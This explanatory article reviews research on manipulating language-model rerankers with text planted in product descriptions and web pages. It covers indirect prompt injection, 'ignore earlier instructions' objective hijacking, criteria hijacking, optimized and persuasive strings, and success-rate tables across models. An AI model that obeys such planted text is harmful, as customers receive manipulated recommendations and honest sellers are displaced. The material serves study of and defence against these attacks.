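# Manipulating language-model rerankers through text planted in candidate documents

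## How language-model rerankers work and where planted text enters

A reranker is the part of a search system that reorders a short list of documents to put the most relevant ones first. For years developers used specialised scoring models for this. Since 2023 they have also used large language models, general-purpose programs that continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and can follow instructions in ordinary language. In an early test, reported in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), GPT-4 was given a written instruction and the passages, and it ranked search results better than purpose-trained models on nearly all of the test sets. Answer engines also have a language model write a reply or a recommendation from the documents that rank highest.

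The people who write candidate documents often gain from a high rank. Sellers write a shop's product descriptions, and web pages come from people who want visitors. Because the model reads this text, they can write it to influence the ranking. Planted text is any text added to a candidate document to change how a model ranks it. Marketers and researchers also use a wider term, generative engine optimization (GEO), for editing one's own content so that answer engines show it more prominently, which includes honest rewriting as well as attacks. There is money at stake. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, cite Amazon's figure that shoppers who use its assistant Rufus are over 60% more likely to complete a purchase, although people who consult a shopping assistant may already be readier to buy.

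### One query, from catalogue to recommendation

Suppose a shop has a catalogue of 1,000 products and a customer searches for "quiet electric coffee grinder". The query passes through three stages. The cut-offs below (ten, five and three) come from the pipeline that Yin and colleagues built on Amazon product data.

The retriever first scores every product in the catalogue, either by word overlap with the query (usually with the BM25 formula) or by dense retrieval, which turns the query and each product into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. It is fast but crude, and it keeps the ten best products. The reranker then reads those ten descriptions alongside the query, reorders them and passes the first five to the generator, the language model that reads them and writes a reply recommending three.

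Models such as GPT-4 are too slow and expensive to run over a whole catalogue, so they rerank only a short list of candidates. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reported that, in 2023 tests, reranking 100 passages with GPT-4 took about 32 seconds and cost about 60 cents per query.

A seller whose grinder ranks ninth in the retriever's results needs the reranker to lift it to fifth or better, or the generator never receives it. The generator then has to choose it over at least two of the other four. The seller controls only the description, and any edit enters before retrieval, so the retriever scores the edited text too. Adding a block of text that has little to do with coffee grinders can weaken the match with the query and drop the product out of the top ten. Many experiments leave out this risk by giving the edited document straight to the model, a shortcut that Yin and colleagues call a frozen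 context.

### Four ways to get a ranking out of a language model

A language model outputs text, which a developer has to turn into a ranking. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Janićijević and colleagues, 2025) compares the four usual ways of doing this.

| Scheme | What the model reads in one call | What it outputs | Calls for ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The query and one document | A relevance score | 10 |
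| Pairwise | The query and two documents | The more relevant of the two | 45, to compare every pair |
| Setwise | The query and a small set, say four | The best document in the set | 3, to find the single best |
| Listwise | The query and the whole list | All the documents in order | 1 |

Pointwise scores usually come from probabilities rather than from the model's written answer. *Zero-Shot Listwise Document Reranking with a Large Language Model* (2023) describes a simple version in which the prompt contains a passage, a query and a true-or-false question about relevance, and the score is the probability that the model's next token is "True". *Beyond Yes and No* (2023) replaces the two answers with several grades of relevance and uses the expected grade as the score. Another variant scores a passage by the probability the model assigns to the query given that passage. All of these need the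 model's token probabilities, which some commercial providers do not offer. A cross-encoder also takes one query and one document as input, but it is trained to output a relevance score directly.

Pairwise and setwise ranking work like a tournament. To find the best of ten candidates using sets of four, the first call picks a winner from four candidates, the second compares that winner with three new ones, and the third compares the winner of the second call with the last three. A sorting algorithm then repeats the process for the next place. Most papers, including *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026), use "setwise" for a model that outputs the label of the one best document, but *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) uses it for a model that picks out a subset of relevant documents.

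*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* popularized listwise ranking, in which each passage gets a label and the model prints the labels from most to least relevant. The ranking usually comes directly from this printed text, without underlying scores, so it can be malformed. Over 97 queries, gpt-3.5-turbo left out passages 153 times and repeated passages 14 times, while GPT-4 left out only one passage but declined to rank 11 times.

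A reranker needs a sliding window to order a long list. With eight passages, a window of four and a step of two, the model first orders places 5 to 8, then 3 to 6, then 1 to 4. Only the top two passages in each window move on to the next, where the model compares them with two new ones. A passage that starts in eighth place therefore has to finish in the top two of the first two windows and first in the third to reach the top of the list. One call is enough for ten short product descriptions.

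### Why the prompt has no firm boundary

Take four of the candidates and a listwise ranker. The prompt opens with the developer's instruction to order four products by relevance to the query, and then come the descriptions:

- A, a hand-cranked coffee grinder
- B, an electric grinder with a low noise rating
- C, a powerful but loud electric grinder
- D, a brush for cleaning grinders

A sensible order is B, A, C, D. But suppose the seller of the brush has added an instruction to D's description for whatever model does the ranking to put D first.

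A person would see at once that this sentence comes from the seller and carries no authority. The model receives the developer's instruction and the seller's sentence as one run of tokens. The software looks up each token in a single table that gives it a list of numbers, its embedding, so the word "first" has the same embedding in both places. The model then computes its answer through attention, a weighted sum over everything earlier in the prompt. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that sum in two:

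new state = (weighted sum over the developer's tokens) + (weighted sum over the documents' tokens)

The same learned transformation turns both parts into a single list of numbers, with no tag to record where each part came from. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) identifies the same problem, that the architecture has no built-in distinction between an instruction and passive data.

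Databases once had a similar problem, where attackers typed commands into a form field and the database ran them. Engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same fix to work for prompt injection, because a language model only ever predicts the next token. He gives an example close to ranking, in which a recruiter's system scores CVs and one candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve the application.

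Developers can make planted text less effective by putting delimiters around each document or by training the model to prioritize the developer's instruction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as good practice, but not a hard security boundary. A seller can also type delimiters into a document, and a trained model can still fail on wording that its training didn't cover.

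Pant and colleagues try to prove that something like this is unavoidable. They consider the best possible detector that uses the model's internal state to classify content as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally common, its error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of state are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the detector is still wrong 5% of the time. For single words the overlap is obvious, because instructions and documents share a vocabulary. For states deeper in the network, which carry the context and matter more, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. The preprint therefore gives a reason to doubt any guarantee, but it doesn't establish how small the error could get in practice.

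Ranking also makes it hard to strictly separate instructions from data. The designer of an email assistant can insist that no document should ever be able to make it delete a file. But a ranker has to let a document's words affect that document's place in the list, because it ranks by relevance. The difficulty is getting the ranker to treat a product description as evidence about the product and not as a command.

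Putting all four documents in one prompt also matters. In pointwise ranking, the model scores B in a call that doesn't include D's text. The brush seller may inflate D's score and move it above its rivals, but A, B and C keep their order relative to one another. In a listwise prompt, D's text is present when the model compares A with B, so it can disparage B, change what "relevant" means for every candidate, or replace the ranking task with a different one. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call a model's failure to separate a document's content from an injected instruction "boundary confusion", and its failure to keep to the original criteria when instructions conflict "priority confusion". They infer both from how rankers behave under attack, so the terms are better treated as descriptions than as established mechanisms.

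### From web spam to indirect prompt injection

Writing for the ranking system is about as old as web search. Early engines gave a lot of weight to the words a page shared with a query, so site owners turned to keyword stuffing, repeating popular search terms far more often than readers needed. This made pages ugly, so some owners hid the extra words, for instance as white text on a white background, which the engine's software still read. By 2005 web spam was common enough for Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina to publish a *Web Spam Taxonomy*. When neural networks took over part of the ranking, researchers turned to word substitution, replacing a few words with near-synonyms until the model's score rose, with little change that a human reader would notice. These attacks were laborious because many required the model's internal parameters, as Qian and colleagues point out, and others needed many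 queries or a surrogate, a model the attacker builds to imitate the target. Rankers of that period mostly output a number and took no instructions in ordinary language, so attackers had little to gain from writing instructions into a document.

The term *prompt injection* dates from 2022 and at first described users who typed something into a chatbot to override its developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that the attacker need not be the user. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into material that the system is likely to retrieve for someone else's query. The team tried this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based assistant, and found that instructions on a web page affected the model even when human visitors could not see them. This was the old hidden-text trick with commands in place of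 keywords. The team also noted that ordinary search engine optimization could get such a page into the results. The paper dealt only briefly with ranking. It covered threats from data theft to self-spreading malware, and its list of possible abuses included undisclosed advertising and the hiding of particular sources. Its demonstrations show that the attack is possible but give no success rate for rankers.

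### What attackers plant, and what access they need

The most direct form of planted text is an instruction to the ranker to prefer the document, or a redefinition of the ranking criterion that makes the document win. The attacker does not need to know which model does the ranking.

An attacker builds an optimized string by appending tokens to the description, calculating which replacements would make the model more likely to put the target first, and swapping them in. The calculation and swap are repeated hundreds or thousands of times. The result may be gibberish, because any effect comes from the model's numerical response to particular tokens rather than the string's meaning. Garbled strings have high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Some newer methods give up a little effectiveness to make the string more readable.

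Persuasive wording reads like ordinary product copy. It may add statistics or quotations, adopt a more authoritative tone, or give reasons to choose the product. Unlike an instruction, it does not depend on the missing boundary between commands and content. A model that separated the two perfectly would still process the persuasive description as content and might rank the product higher because of it.

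Researchers sort attackers by their access to the reranker. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how each token affects the output. Optimizing a planted string normally requires these gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit queries and look at the resulting ranks, which is enough to refine a persuasive text by trial and error. A no-access attacker cannot query the system or see its weights, and has to rely on a fixed instruction or a general style of rewriting.

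The labels vary somewhat from paper to paper. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes one method as a black-box attack although it makes a single call to a writing model and never queries the ranker. It also separates access to the model from knowledge of the prompt. An attacker with all the weights of an open model may still not know what instruction a shop has put around its product list. The planted string then has to work under a prompt the attacker has never seen.

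### Measuring a change in rank

The attacker cares about one document and the customer cares about the whole list, so experiments need two kinds of measure.

For the customer's side the standard is nDCG@10, which goes back to Järvelin and Kekäläinen in 2002. Each document in the top ten has a gain that reflects its relevance. Dividing the gain at place *i* by log₂(*i* + 1) makes lower places count for less, and the sum of the results is the DCG. Dividing that by the DCG of the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1, which some papers multiply by 100. The Amazon data in Yin and colleagues' pipeline study assigns a gain of 1 to an exact match, 0.1 to a substitute, 0.01 to a complement and 0 to an irrelevant product. In the grinder example B is an exact match, A and C are substitutes, and the brush D is a complement:

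- Honest order B, A, C, D: 1/1 + 0.1/1.585 + 0.1/2 + 0.01/2.322 = 1.117
- Attacked order D, B, A, C: 0.01/1 + 1/1.585 + 0.1/2 + 0.1/2.322 = 0.734

The honest order is the best possible, so its nDCG is 1. The attacked order has an nDCG of 0.734/1.117, or about 0.66. Nearly all of the loss comes from B dropping one place.

Nimase and colleagues measure an attacker's success by normalized rank gain, which they define as the rank before the edit minus the rank after it, divided by one less than the number of items in the list. A brush that goes from fourth to first in a list of four scores (4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1, the maximum. A grinder that climbs from ninth to fourth in a list of ten scores (9 − 4)/9, or 0.56. A product that drops out of the model's output is counted as one place below last.

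Planted text can raise a document's rank without changing nDCG. If it moved C above A, C would have a rank gain of 1/3, but nDCG would stay the same because A and C are equally relevant. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds nDCG@10 to the usual success rates because a model may change which of two useless documents it ranks higher without harming anyone.

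Attack success rate, the most common figure in this literature, needs even more care because studies define success differently. In one study it means first place in the list, and in another it means appearing anywhere among three recommendations. A product that climbs from seventh to third would fail the first test but could well pass the second. Nimase and colleagues found that 9% of products in their data rank first without any edit, so they report separately how often an edit moves a product into first place.

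Even without an attacker, rankers have a position bias, which means they favour documents in certain places in the prompt, whatever the documents contain. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, gpt-3.5-turbo reached an nDCG@10 of 65.8 (out of 100) when the passages arrived in BM25 order, 32.8 when that order was reversed and 25.2 when it was random. Some of the drop may instead come from errors that accumulate from one sliding window to the next. Still, a flawless ranker with the same settings (windows of 20, steps of 10) would bring the same ten best passages to the top from any starting order.

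Document order can distort an experiment on planted text, since an edited document might rise only because it was in a favorable position when the model read it. Qian and colleagues therefore show the model each pair of documents in both orders. Nimase and colleagues shuffle every list ten times, use the same ten orders with and without the edit, and take the median rank.

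## Experiments with planted instructions

The most direct planted text is an instruction to the ranker, and this was enough to manipulate most of the models that researchers tested in 2025. Qian and colleagues wrote two kinds of instruction and tested them on eight language models. In many settings, the passage containing the instruction ranked first more than 90% of the time. The attacker in these experiments writes the text once and never queries the ranker.

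### Replacing the task or redefining relevance

Decision objective hijacking replaces the ranking task with an easier one. The attacker adds an arbitrary marker to the document, followed by text that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, stop judging relevance and output the label of whichever passage contains the marker. If the seller of the grinder-cleaning brush did this, the model would look for a symbol instead of working out which product suits a customer who wants a quiet grinder. The attacker has to guess the format of the ranker's answer, since a text written for pairwise ranking asks for one of two letters. Qian and colleagues accept that this limits the technique and describe it as an extreme proof of concept.

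Decision criteria hijacking changes what counts as relevant without changing the task. The planted text instructs the model to treat the passage with the marker as the most relevant one, whatever its content, and to give the marker more weight than anything else. The model still compares or sorts documents and answers in the developer's format, so the same text can be used against pairwise, setwise and listwise rankers. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or its prompt, which is why Qian and colleagues consider this the more practical threat.

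### The test and its results

The passages came from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a series of search evaluations in which human assessors grade how relevant each passage is to a query. For each combination of model, technique and ranking scheme, the team built up to 4,096 instances. A pairwise instance had two passages with different grades, and a setwise or listwise instance had four in shuffled order. The model ranked the original passages, then ranked them again after the team added the instruction to a passage the model had not chosen. The attack succeeded if that passage now came first.

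Yin and colleagues reran the experiments in February 2026 for *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, a separate paper from their pipeline study. They describe adding the instruction to the passage that the model ranks lower when neither passage contains it. The original appendix instead says the instruction goes into the passage with the lower human grade. Both accounts lead to the same passage whenever the model's ranking without the instruction agrees with the human assessors.

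The table gives success rates in percent on the 2019 data, with the instruction at the end of the passage. The first number in each cell comes from Qian and colleagues and the second from the rerun by Yin and colleagues.

| Model | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, objective | Listwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 / 100 | 3 / 3 | 92 / 73 | 69 / 71 | 16 / 30 | 29 / 18 |
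| Qwen3-8B | 91 / 96 | 27 / 8 | 72 / 87 | 62 / 84 | 20 / 22 | 29 / 38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85 / 90 | 98 / 98 | 91 / 89 | 97 / 97 | 49 / 43 | 93 / 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99 / 96 | 95 / 95 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 96 | 52 / 55 | 98 / 97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99 / 96 | 92 / 92 | 96 / 94 | 91 / 89 | 45 / 55 | 96 / 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 / 99 | 71 / 71 | 98 / 95 | 91 / 91 | 95 / 93 | 98 / 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 55 | 100 / 100 |
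| GPT-4.1-mini | 98 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 59 / 40 | 100 / 100 |

The number after each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns during training. OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-4.1-mini.

In pairwise ranking, objective hijacking worked at least 85% of the time on every model, but results for criteria hijacking varied widely. It worked on all 4,096 pairs with GPT-4.1-mini, but on only 27% with Qwen3-8B and 3% with Qwen3-1.7B. In listwise ranking, the order of the two techniques reversed for most of the larger models, with criteria hijacking succeeding at least 92% of the time and objective hijacking often only about half the time. This fits how the techniques work, since a request for one marked passage is a poor match for a prompt that asks for a whole list.

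Low rates are harder to interpret than high ones. A ranker that ordered four passages at random would put the planted one first a quarter of the time, so listwise rates between 16% and 38% for the two smallest models are weak evidence that the instruction had any effect. Neither paper reports a control in which the added text is harmless, so it is unclear what a rate of 5% means, though the omission hardly matters for a rate of 99%.

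The rates also count only valid answers. In the original listwise tests, Gemma-3-27B gave fewer than 300 valid answers per technique on the 2019 data, so its 95% success rate comes from 243 successes in 256 valid answers. The rerun got over 3,800 valid answers from the same model, with a similar success rate.

### What the reproduction changed

Yin and colleagues mostly got the same results with different software versions and their own server settings. On the 2019 data, their rates differed from the originals by an average of about two percentage points in pairwise ranking and three to six in setwise ranking. The largest gaps were in the two smallest models. For Qwen3-8B, pairwise criteria hijacking fell from 27% to 8%, while setwise criteria hijacking rose from 62% to 84%. The team suspects small differences in the computing environment but could not identify them.

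Yin and colleagues also found that the original prompt for objective hijacking in listwise ranking contained an error that made models return invalid output. They corrected it after consulting the original team, and the second numbers in that column come from the corrected version. The correction did not make the attack much stronger. Results for four of the eight models changed by less than seven points, and Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini became less vulnerable, so objective hijacking does seem to be weaker against listwise rankers.

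### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Qian and colleagues concluded that stronger models are easier to hijack. Yin and colleagues tested this claim on more model sizes from two families and broadly confirmed it. In the Gemma-3 family, the success rate of objective hijacking in pairwise ranking rose from 16% at 1 billion parameters to 61% at 4 billion, 96% at 12 billion and 99% at 27 billion.

The Qwen3 family doesn't follow this trend. The same attack succeeded against its smallest member, Qwen3-0.6B, 99.9% of the time, more often than against any larger Qwen3 model. Under pairwise criteria hijacking, the success rate was 75% for the 0.6 billion parameter model, 3% for 1.7 billion, 8% for 8 billion, 98% for 14 billion and 95% for 32 billion. Testing only the three middle sizes would therefore show a steep rise with scale, while testing only the two smallest would show a steep fall.

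Model size is also confounded with competence. A planted instruction works only if the model can understand it and produce the requested output, and some very small models can't do that for any instruction. Gemma-3-1B was one of the least vulnerable models in the study, but its nDCG@10 on clean lists was only 0.233, less than half the 0.506 that the BM25 retriever achieved by itself. Its low attack rate is weak evidence of security because the model could barely rank documents even without an attack.

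A small test in the original paper found the opposite. Qian and colleagues took ten queries on everyday topics, fetched the top ten Google results for each, and added a planted instruction to the end of the page that the model had ranked last. The appendix calls the technique a "Shift Definition Attack", apparently an earlier name for criteria hijacking. Averaged over eleven wordings of the ranking prompt, the page rose by about 3.5 places with Llama-3-8B and 1.5 with the larger Llama-3-70B. Ten queries are too few to outweigh thousands of benchmark instances, but the test used full web pages rather than short passages, and the 70B model's shift of one or two places out of a possible nine is much weaker than the near-certain success on the benchmark.

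Among models that are good enough to rank documents, vulnerability therefore tends to vary with size, most strongly for criteria hijacking, but there are large exceptions.

### Where the instruction sits and how long the document is

Qian and colleagues tried criteria hijacking at the start of passages on four models and concluded that placement does not matter. But in their own results, Qwen3-32B's pairwise rate fell from 95% with the text at the end to 59% at the start. Yin and colleagues found almost the same drop, to 58%. For most models, placement made little difference in pairwise ranking, but in setwise ranking the attack usually worked better at the end. The advantage was roughly 20 points for most Qwen3 sizes under criteria hijacking, and 10 to 20 for Gemma-3 under objective hijacking.

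Attackers choose where to put the planted text, so the higher figure is usually the relevant one. The exception is a ranker that truncates long documents, which would remove text at the end before the model read it.

Longer documents seemed to offer some protection. Yin and colleagues repeated the attacks on four specialised collections. The attacks succeeded most often on DBpedia, whose entries average 50 words, less often on TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection averaging 161 words, and less often still on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments averaging 292. The team suggests that an instruction makes up more of the text in a short document and so may draw more of the model's attention. The small effect on full web pages in the original paper is consistent with this explanation.

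But nobody lengthened the same documents and repeated the attack, and the collections differ in subject and grading as well as length. SciFact, a fact-checking collection, breaks the pattern, with shorter documents than Touché-2020 yet lower success rates. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its two-level relevance grades, though they did not test that explanation either. The ordering of the models did carry over between collections. A model's average success rate on the TREC data had a correlation of 0.97 with its average on the specialised collections.

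### Damage to the whole list

Yin and colleagues measured how much planted instructions worsen a full page of results, which a high success rate on groups of four does not show. They used BM25 to retrieve the top 100 candidates for each of the 2019 queries, planted instructions in every candidate that the assessors had graded 0, and passed the candidates to a setwise ranker. The table gives the resulting nDCG@10 for a selection of models.

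| Model | Clean | Objective, at end | Objective, at start | Criteria, at end | Criteria, at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.311 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.140 | 0.247 | 0.180 | 0.204 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.695 | 0.162 | 0.517 | 0.134 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.297 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

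Qwen3-14B was the best ranker on clean lists, but objective hijacking cut its score from 0.746 to 0.140. A shop under this attack would get much better results from the BM25 order alone, which scored 0.506. Averaged over all 15 models and four attack settings, the score fell from 0.658 to 0.295. Three of the models (Gemma-3-1B and two versions of Flan-T5) hardly changed, and the other twelve lost about two thirds of their score. The original paper reported a similar drop for Llama-3-70B, from 0.743 to 0.074.

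Yin and colleagues also conclude that the attacks lower larger models' scores more. This is partly because better rankers start with higher scores and so can lose more. With objective hijacking at the end of the passage, the Qwen3 models all finished between 0.14 and 0.18, whether they had started at 0.55 or 0.75.

Causing this collapse requires knowing which of the 100 candidates are irrelevant and editing all of those, which no single seller could do. With so many planted passages, the model often has to choose between several that each contain an instruction to rank it first, and irrelevant passages fill the top ten. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are unlikely in practice.

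Suppose the top ten documents in a list are all equally relevant, and one attacker pushes an irrelevant document into first place. The other nine places still hold relevant documents, and nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.78. The loss is larger when only one or two documents are relevant, but one attacker mostly wastes a single place in the customer's results. The success rates on small groups are a better guide to the attacker's own prospects, but even those assume that the retriever still finds the document after the edit, and in later experiments it often didn't.

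### Flan-T5's resistance

Flan-T5-XL and Llama-3.1-8B both scored 0.695 on lists without planted instructions. With planted instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell as low as 0.134, while Flan-T5-XL's stayed within 0.02 of its original value. Flan-T5-XL's resistance therefore can't be attributed to poor ranking ability, as Gemma-3-1B's can.

Flan-T5 is a family of encoder-decoder models that Google released in 2022. The encoder processes the whole prompt, letting each token draw on the tokens before and after it, and the decoder then generates the answer. The other models in these tests are decoder-only, so each token can draw only on earlier tokens.

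Yin and colleagues report that planted instructions succeeded on average 3.2% of the time against Flan-T5-Large (0.8 billion parameters) and 3.3% against Flan-T5-XL (3 billion), compared with 50% against Qwen3-0.6B and 43% against Qwen3-1.7B. The Flan-T5 averages cover only the eight pairwise and setwise settings, because those models produced no valid output in listwise ranking, with or without an attack. The Qwen3 averages cover twelve settings, including listwise ranking, where those models resisted the attacks best. Excluding listwise ranking widens the gap by raising the averages to 70% for Qwen3-0.6B and 56% for Qwen3-1.7B.

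Flan-T5's ranking quality sometimes rose slightly under attack. With criteria hijacking at the start of passages, Flan-T5-XL improved from 0.695 to 0.714, a statistically significant gain. Only irrelevant passages carried the planted text, so the ranking may have improved because the model treated that text as off-topic and ranked those passages lower, though nobody has tested this explanation.

Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions helps the encoder process the passage as a whole and makes the model less biased toward whatever comes last. They also suggest that Flan-T5's early training on filling in missing text may have made it better at detecting material that doesn't fit. Both ideas are conjecture, and their own results don't fit the first very well. In setwise objective hijacking, the attack on Flan-T5-Large succeeded 7.3% of the time with the instruction at the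 end and 0.1% with it at the start, so the model was still more vulnerable to instructions at the end. In pairwise ranking, the attack on Qwen3-0.6B, a decoder-only model, succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the instruction in either position.

Flan-T5 also differs from Qwen3 and Gemma-3 in age, training data and the kind of instructions it learned to follow, and it may be worse at following unexpected commands. Testing whether its design explains the result would require two models with the same training but different designs. The finding covers only one old model family and two fixed instructions. Other kinds of text may still work, as attacks on monoT5, a cross-encoder from the wider T5 family, suggest. Yin and colleagues also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It was about as vulnerable as an ordinary model of similar size (85%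 versus 84%).

### Models released in 2026

The newest models in both papers date from 2025, and two later studies suggest that planted instructions have become less reliable since then.

Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds and asked for a ranked recommendation. Four of the documents were about Edifier, a lesser-known brand, and one of those four contained a planted instruction. The share of rankings with the Edifier product in the top two rose from 17% to 40% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It rose from 24% to 82% with the newer GPT-5.4, although in that test Paeng had also tripled the length of the document containing the instruction.

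The instruction backfired on Anthropic's larger models. The share fell from 54% to 8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It changed little with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, from 14% to 12%. Within this family, the larger models were worse targets for an attacker, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma-3.

With Opus, the planted instruction also hurt Edifier more than removing the document did. Edifier made the top two in 28% of trials when Paeng replaced the document with a review of another brand, but in only 8% when the document contained the instruction. The brand's other three documents were unchanged in both cases. A seller might therefore be able to hurt a competitor by planting an instruction in a page about the competitor's product.

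Paeng attributes the reversal to safety training, but the two companies' models differ in other ways that could also explain it. The study is a single-author workshop paper on one product type, with 50 trials per condition for the larger Claude models. The effect was also weaker for better-known brands. With a version of the attack that added padding and persuasive text, Opus recommended Apple's earbuds in 42% of trials instead of 76%, but the drop for Samsung's Galaxy earbuds, from 34% to 20%, could have been due to chance.

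In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) captured web pages for recommendation queries and had an automated attacker edit one page to manipulate Claude Haiku 4.5 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5, with up to 20 attempts for each of 23 techniques. The attacker got its chosen business to first place in 62 of 124 trials. Here too, flat statements that the business ranked first, and ready-made lists with it at the top, generally worked better than instructions, though the margin depended on the model. Paeng saw something similar with Sonnet 4.6, where boastful claims and other persuasive wording without any instruction raised Edifier's share from 26% to 70%.

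Both studies show that a 2026 model can react very differently to a planted command. But neither used the pairwise, setwise or listwise prompts of the earlier work, so their results can't be used to extend its comparison of model sizes.

### What is known about the cause

Qian and colleagues blame two failures: boundary confusion, in which the model mistakes the seller's text for the developer's, and priority confusion, in which it recognises the seller's text but follows it anyway. Either failure could produce a high success rate, so success rates can't distinguish them.

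In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a query and four web documents and asked each model to pick the single best source. The developer's prompt described the documents as untrusted and told the model never to follow requests inside them. Adding an instruction to one document still changed the choice in 59% of cases with Llama 3 8B, 43% with OLMo 2 7B, and 31% with both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 4B. These figures count any change of choice, including a switch to a document without the instruction.

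To find where in the model the switch happened, Sun and colleagues tested attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. They reran the attacked prompt while replacing one head's output with its output from the clean run. In Llama 3 8B, restoring the best head raised the probability of the original choice by 32 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the next best. Further interventions indicated that this head copies whichever option it attends to, and that the planted text redirects its attention. In Qwen3 4B, the effect was spread across more heads. The best one restored 14 points, and several others restored nearly as much.

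This is a causal measurement, which the earlier explanations lack, but it doesn't support an explanation specific to commands. In three of the four models, the same head also ranked first or second when the team used ordinary persuasive paragraphs to move the model away from a correct answer in a factual quiz. The head seems to carry the model's choice between options, whatever changed it.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) provides more direct evidence for boundary confusion. The paper used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal state which role the model assigns to a piece of text, such as the user's words or the model's own reasoning. It found that when a text's style conflicts with the tags around it, the model assigns the role that matches the style, so it internally represents injected text as the role the text imitates. These are roles in a conversation,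 so applying the finding to product descriptions in a ranking prompt is still an inference.

Claude Opus 4.6 can recognise a planted instruction and still be influenced by it. In one variant of the earbud test, Paeng required the model to state whether each document contained an injection before making a recommendation. Opus identified the planted instruction in every trial, and in 96% it wrote that it would ignore the manipulation and judge the products on their merits. It then put the Edifier product in its top two in 4% of trials, compared with 72% when it reasoned step by step about clean documents.

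## Experiments on rerankers that score one document at a time

A pointwise reranker scores each document in a separate call, so it never chooses one document over another. If the seller of a grinder-cleaning brush writes that the brush should come first, the call contains no other documents to rank it against.

The seller can still raise the brush's own score. Suppose the quiet electric grinder scores 0.9, the hand-cranked one 0.6, the loud one 0.5 and the brush 0.2. Text that lifts the brush to 0.7 moves it from fourth place to second, but it would need more than 0.9 to rank first. The effect of the same edit on rank therefore depends on the competitors' scores, and it could be enough for first place on a query where they are weaker.

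An instruction might get a general-purpose language model to call the brush relevant, but many pointwise rerankers are small models trained only to output a score. The attacks below use text that contains no instruction.

### Words from the ranker's own prompt

monoT5 is a cross-encoder built from T5, the encoder-decoder model that Flan-T5 also comes from. Its prompt follows a fixed template, with one label before the query, another before the document and the label "Relevant" at the end. Its developers trained it to continue with "true" or "false", and the score is the probability of "true".

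Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, tested whether adding words from the reranker's prompt template to a document raises its predicted probability of relevance. The attacker needs to know the template but not the query or the model's weights, so the same edit can work for every query. The team edited the top 1,000 BM25 results for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries, one document at a time, by inserting a word one to five times at the start, at the end or in a random place.

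The table gives the average number of places gained on the 2019 data for four sizes of monoT5, apparently in the best of the 15 settings for each word and model. The team wrote the first two words as labels, like those in the template.

| Planted word | Small | Base | Large | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevant | +13 | +64 | +15 | −4 |
| information | +112 | +57 | −4 | +6 |
| irrelevant | −1 | +31 | −4 | −7 |
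| important | −2 | −5 | +1 | +42 |

Planting the word "relevant" in documents moved 78% of them up in monoT5-base's ranking. The largest model resisted that word but not "important", so its resistance to one word is weak evidence that it will resist another.

The results count against the idea that the planted text answers the relevance question in advance and the model then avoids contradicting it. On monoT5-base, adding "true" after the planted label cut the gain to 31 places, while adding "false" cut it only to 47. Even "irrelevant" raised documents. "Information", the team's neutral control, worked about as well as "relevant" on the base model and far better on the small one. Such control words had little effect on models outside the T5 family, which led Parry and colleagues to suspect that the form of the template matters.

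The team describes BM25 as unaffected, and it's true that no planted word ever raised a document in its ranking. But a typical single word lowered the document by about 22 places, because BM25 penalises length and the word didn't appear in the query. If a shop passes only ten products to the reranker, adding the word could remove the product before monoT5 scores it.

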